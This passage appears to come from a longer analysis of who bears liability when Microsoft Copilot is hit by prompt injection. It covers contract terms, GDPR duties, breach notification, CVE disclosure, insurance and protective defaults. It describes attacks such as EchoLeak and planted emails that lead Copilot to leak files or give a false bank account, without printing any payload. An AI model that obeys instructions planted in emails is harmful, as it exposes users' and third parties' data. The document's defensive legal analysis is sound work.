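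By that standard, the label fault of January 2026 was Microsoft's failure. Customers had written their DLP rules, and Microsoft's code didn't apply them.

Responsibility for planted emails is harder to assign. In the general version of its model, Microsoft says that whoever performs a task is usually responsible for it, but that a provider may offer a security control to customers as a setting. Microsoft checks what Copilot retrieves. But once it offered the external-email rule as an option, customers became partly responsible for keeping planted text out, even though the weakness had not changed. A vendor can therefore move some responsibility to its customers by adding a setting, even if few of them notice it.

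### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft considers an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or an action the user didn't intend. Its severity classification for AI systems, in a version from 2024, rates the possible outcomes as follows:

| What the injection lets an attacker do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or act on her behalf without any action from her | Critical |
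| Do the same, but only if she clicks or otherwise takes part | Important |
| Influence the assistant's answer | Content-related issue |

Content-related issues, which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles, can still be expensive. Suppose a planted email makes Copilot give the wrong bank account number for a supplier, and a clerk pays $200,000 into it. No data left the company and Copilot took no action itself, so on this scale the attack may count only as influencing an answer. Microsoft might fix the problem anyway, but the customer couldn't rely on the classification to show it was a security flaw.

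### Microsoft's contract terms

Microsoft's main security promises are in its Data Protection Addendum. In the April 2025 edition, Microsoft (2025) agrees to use "appropriate technical and organizational measures", follow standards such as ISO 27001 and pay for independent audits, but it doesn't promise that every attack will fail.

In return, the customer accepts that it is "solely responsible" for deciding whether Microsoft's measures meet its needs, and acknowledges that those measures provide an appropriate level of security for its personal data. Microsoft could cite that acknowledgement after a theft, although it wouldn't bind a regulator.

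A separate document, the Microsoft Customer Agreement, covers liability. In an older copy on the British government's contracts website, Microsoft limits its liability for a subscription product to the fees the customer paid for it in the 12 months before the incident. Customers can recover only direct damages, which exclude lost profits and lost business information. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or most breaches of confidentiality. But it does apply to all claims about customer data, including confidentiality claims, and customer data includes the emails and files that a copilot can leak.

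Suppose a company pays $150,000 a year for Copilot, and a theft costs it $1 million in investigations and legal work and $3 million in lost profits. It can't recover the lost profits. Even if a court treated the whole $1 million as direct damages, the company would get at most $150,000, less than 4% of its loss, unless it could prove something as serious as gross negligence. To get even that much, it would have to show that Microsoft had broken the contract or was otherwise at fault.

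An indemnity is a promise to defend the other party against an outsider's claim and pay any resulting award. Microsoft's indemnity in the agreement covers intellectual property claims, such as one that a Microsoft product infringes a patent. The Customer Copyright Commitment in Microsoft's current product terms extends this to text and images that customers generate with its AI products. Neither promise covers a claim from a patient whose records leaked because of a planted email.

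Customers also indemnify Microsoft. Under the older agreement, a customer must defend Microsoft if somebody alleges that the customer's use of a product "violates the law or harms a third party". If patients sued both the hospital and Microsoft, Microsoft might invoke this clause. The hospital would reply that a flaw in Copilot, not the hospital's use of it, had harmed the patients, and it isn't obvious who would win.

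The terms for preview features are weaker still. Microsoft provides previews "as-is" and says in the addendum that customers shouldn't use them to process personal data unless it states otherwise. The external-email rule is due to stay in preview until June 2027, and mailboxes are full of personal data, so a company that wants to use the rule should ask Microsoft in writing whether it can process personal data under this preview.

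These terms can differ between customers. *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* (Sharp, 2026) notes that Microsoft issued a newer edition of the addendum in September 2025, and the edition in force when a customer buys or renews normally applies for the whole subscription. Large customers may also have negotiated amendments. Most of them would benefit more from a higher liability limit for data theft than from another general promise of good security.

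### Google's and IPsoft's terms

Google's terms for Workspace are similar. According to Tech Issues Today's *Google updates Workspace terms with new liability cap*, Google limits its liability to 12 months' fees for paid services and, since October 2024, to $5,000 for free services.

Google lists Gemini for Workspace among the AI services it covers with an additional indemnity. It says the indemnity covers claims "like copyright infringement", whether they arise from the data it used to train a model or from the model's output. A customer might argue that a leaked document counts as the model's output, but the indemnity is plainly aimed at infringement, and it would be unwise to count on it after a prompt injection.

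Google also gives previews less protection. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes terms under which unreleased features have neither a service guarantee nor an indemnity. The September 2025 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which applies to Google Cloud, barred customers from using such previews commercially without written permission.

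Smaller suppliers may offer less protection. IPsoft, which makes conversational AI software, does not cover claims that its AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property. It also applies its main contract's liability limits to its AI features.

### Data-protection duties when the flaw is the vendor's

Under the EU's GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that uses Copilot is normally the controller, and Microsoft is its processor. Article 28 requires the controller to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. Article 32 requires both to take security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost.

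A flaw in Copilot doesn't excuse everything the customer did. If a hospital's patient records were stolen, a regulator could ask why 4,000 people had permission to open them, whether anyone had assessed the risk of prompt injection, and why an available blocking control was off.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the controller's security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. A hospital that had left the external-email rule off for its complaints department would be in a better position if it had a dated note explaining why.

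Regulators can also punish processors directly. In March 2025 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack in 2022. Advanced had not fully deployed multi-factor authentication. That lapse had a well-known remedy, so the fine is weak evidence of how a regulator would treat prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely.

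People harmed by a breach can claim compensation from the controller or the processor under Article 82 of the GDPR. If both are responsible for the same damage, either may have to pay the full amount, and can then recover the other's share. Microsoft's liability limit doesn't reduce what patients can claim, because they never signed the contract. Microsoft might still argue that the limit applies to what the hospital can recover from it afterwards.

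Nobody has publicly documented a theft by these routes, so courts and regulators have had little opportunity to decide how vendors and customers should share responsibility for one.

### Deadlines for reporting a breach

Article 33 of the GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected too. A processor must notify the controller "without undue delay".

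Microsoft promises to notify customers within 72 hours of officially declaring a security incident. Suppose an attacker steals a hospital's data on 1 March, and Microsoft investigates for ten days and declares an incident on 11 March. Microsoft could tell the hospital on 14 March, and the hospital could tell its regulator on 17 March. Both would have met their 72-hour limits, even though the regulator heard about the theft 16 days after it happened.

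The hospital remains responsible for its own legal notices. Under the addendum, it must also keep its contact details with Microsoft up to date, since a warning sent to a former employee could use up much of the time available. Microsoft also says that notifying a customer is not an admission of fault.

### What customers learn about repaired flaws

Microsoft's promise to notify customers applies to actual breaches. When researchers find a flaw but Microsoft knows of no theft, customers have to rely on other sources, such as entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue.

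Cloud providers used to leave most of their repaired flaws out of the CVE catalogue. In 2022, Microsoft told The Record that it assigned CVE numbers only when customers had to act (*Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*). In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would publish entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install, and would mark them so that administrators could filter them out.

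The resulting entries are brief. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the usual statement that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the flaw and users need do nothing. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows EchoLeak's official description, a single sentence saying an attacker could "disclose information over a network". An administrator couldn't tell from it that the attack began with an email or which settings would have limited the loss.

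EchoLeak's entry appeared on 11 June 2025. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed makes sense because a public description could help attackers. That reason mostly disappears after the fix, at least for a service that Microsoft repairs for everyone at once.

Less severe flaws may get no entry at all. Microsoft's 2024 promise covers critical flaws, but Microsoft rates data theft that needs a click as only "important". It gave the same rating to the 2025 audit-log flaw, which it didn't plan to tell customers about. Notice of that flaw was more useful to customers than many other notices, because they needed to know that some of their records were incomplete.

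Security Point Break (2026) makes a similar point about eight cloud flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026, none of which required customers to act: "Microsoft patched the problem. You own the exposure." The second sentence is too sweeping, since Microsoft has duties as a processor, but a company can't tell from the fix whether anyone had already used the flaw against it. To investigate, the company needs to know when the flaw appeared, when Microsoft fixed it, and what an attack would have left in the logs.

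Microsoft commits in the addendum to providing information that customers reasonably request about its security practices. A customer could cite this commitment when asking for those dates, although Microsoft might reply that the history of one flaw isn't a "practice".

### What insurance may not cover

Insurers can cover some of the cost, but companies can't assume their existing policies cover a copilot. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover things such as injury and damage to other people's property. Companies usually insure against data theft under a separate cyber policy.

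A cyber insurance policy may not clearly cover a zero-click attack. Suppose a company's policy pays for losses from "unauthorised access" to its systems, and an attacker who never logged in gets Copilot to open files with the finance director's valid permissions. The company would argue that the attacker had no authority to use her access. The insurer might answer that nobody broke in, or that the failure happened in Microsoft's systems, which some policies treat differently from the company's own.

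The insurer would also want evidence of a theft, and Copilot's audit logs may not provide any. Before renewing its policy, a company should describe a zero-click attack to its insurer and ask it to say in writing whether the policy would pay.

A customer that deploys Copilot should be careful about what it tells its insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. A company that tells its insurer it blocks outside email from Copilot should therefore disclose any exemptions, such as one for the sales team.

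### Should the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay?

Contracts and laws settle who has to pay, but not who ought to. One answer comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Applied to Copilot, the argument runs:

1. A loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to prevent the next one.
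2. Microsoft can prevent zero-click thefts more cheaply than its customers can.
3. Microsoft should therefore pay for them.

The claim about cost is convincing for flaws in the service itself. If Microsoft could close an image flaw for $2 million, while 50,000 customers would each have to spend $1,000 on a partial workaround, the workarounds would cost 25 times as much as the fix. The claim fails for oversharing, because Microsoft would have to study 50,000 companies to learn who should be able to open which files, and each company is much better placed to determine that itself.

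Most thefts would involve failures by both the vendor and the customer. A flaw in Copilot lets the data out, and the customer's excessive permissions make the loss larger. If Microsoft had to pay for every loss in full, its customers would have less reason to clean up their permissions. In other fields, courts reduce a claimant's compensation when the claimant was partly at fault, and they could do the same here. A hospital whose patient files were open to all staff would then recover less than one that had restricted them.

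Microsoft could also object that it doesn't know what its customers' data is worth, which is a reasonable argument for some limit on liability. A florist and a firm that advises on takeovers may pay the same price per user, though a theft from the firm could cost a thousand times as much. If Microsoft had to cover both losses in full, it would have to charge the florist for the firm's risk or price Copilot by each customer's risk, as insurers do. But this doesn't justify a limit of one year's fees, which may leave Microsoft with little financial reason, apart from damage to its reputation, to prevent even a large loss.

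### Does a customer accept the risk by deploying?

The opposing argument relies on consent:

1. Someone who knowingly and freely takes a risk can't fairly make another party pay when it goes wrong.
2. Customers know that prompt injection has no complete fix.
3. They are free not to deploy Copilot.
4. Customers who deploy it should therefore bear the loss from a prompt injection.

Microsoft and Britain's NCSC have both publicly warned that some attacks will succeed, so a security chief who deployed Copilot in 2026 could hardly claim surprise if the model followed instructions in an attacker's email.

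But a customer can know that models can be fooled without knowing that the barriers around them are broken. Microsoft also told customers that it designs its systems so that a successful injection "will not lead to security impacts for customers", and that programs in Copilot's sandbox couldn't reach the internet. A customer who believed those statements accepted the risk that the model would be fooled while the barriers held, but in ReLeak the barriers failed too.

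A company can decline to buy Copilot licences, as some do, but it has less choice about features that Microsoft adds after the company has trained its staff and reorganised its work around the product. Small customers also can't bargain over the terms on which they accept the risk.

The customer's consent also can't settle what anyone owes to the people described in the stolen files. A patient, for example, didn't choose the hospital's copilot and probably doesn't know it exists. The hospital can't accept the risk on her behalf, even if it has accepted that risk in its dealings with Microsoft.

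Together, the two arguments support the view that Microsoft should pay when a barrier only it can repair doesn't work as it has described, and that customers should bear the part of the loss that comes from needless access or from a risk they understood and chose. Microsoft's standard terms favour the company much more than this division would.

### A protective setting that ships switched off

The external-email rule is a hard case for both arguments, because Microsoft built the protection but left it off by default.

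Microsoft could easily change the default, but its customers' salespeople and lawyers would lose answers they need. Each customer knows which employees those are, and Microsoft doesn't. The least disruptive solution may be for Microsoft to make administrators choose when they set up Copilot, with a plain explanation of what the rule blocks and what employees would lose.

Suppose 1,000 companies use Copilot, and 600 of them would want to stop it from using outside email when it answers their executives. If the rule is off by default and only 100 companies find it and turn it on, the other 500 go without protection they want. If the rule is on for executives by default, the 400 companies that don't want it lose some useful answers, but they would soon notice the missing emails and could turn it off. A company without the protection wouldn't notice the gap until after a theft, and perhaps not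 even then. That difference favours protective defaults where administrators can easily reverse them.

A customer accepted the risk if its administrator read about the rule, considered the sales team's needs and left it off, but not if the administrator had never heard of it. Microsoft's addendum blurs this difference by treating a customer's product configuration as part of the customer's instructions to Microsoft. A lawyer could therefore present an untouched default as an instruction to let Copilot read strangers' email. That argument might hold under the contract, but an untouched default is weak evidence that the customer consented to the risk.

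The customer's responsibility also depends on which controls were available at the time. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations open to EchoLeak. Customers then had no dependable way to block outside email, so not blocking it can't count as accepting the risk. Customers can now use the preview, but they have a fair reason to hesitate, because Microsoft provides it "as-is" and may not intend it for personal data. That reason will no longer apply once the rule is generally available. If a company then knowingly leaves the rule off for its finance director, it will have a much weaker complaint about a planted email than EchoLeak's victims would have had.
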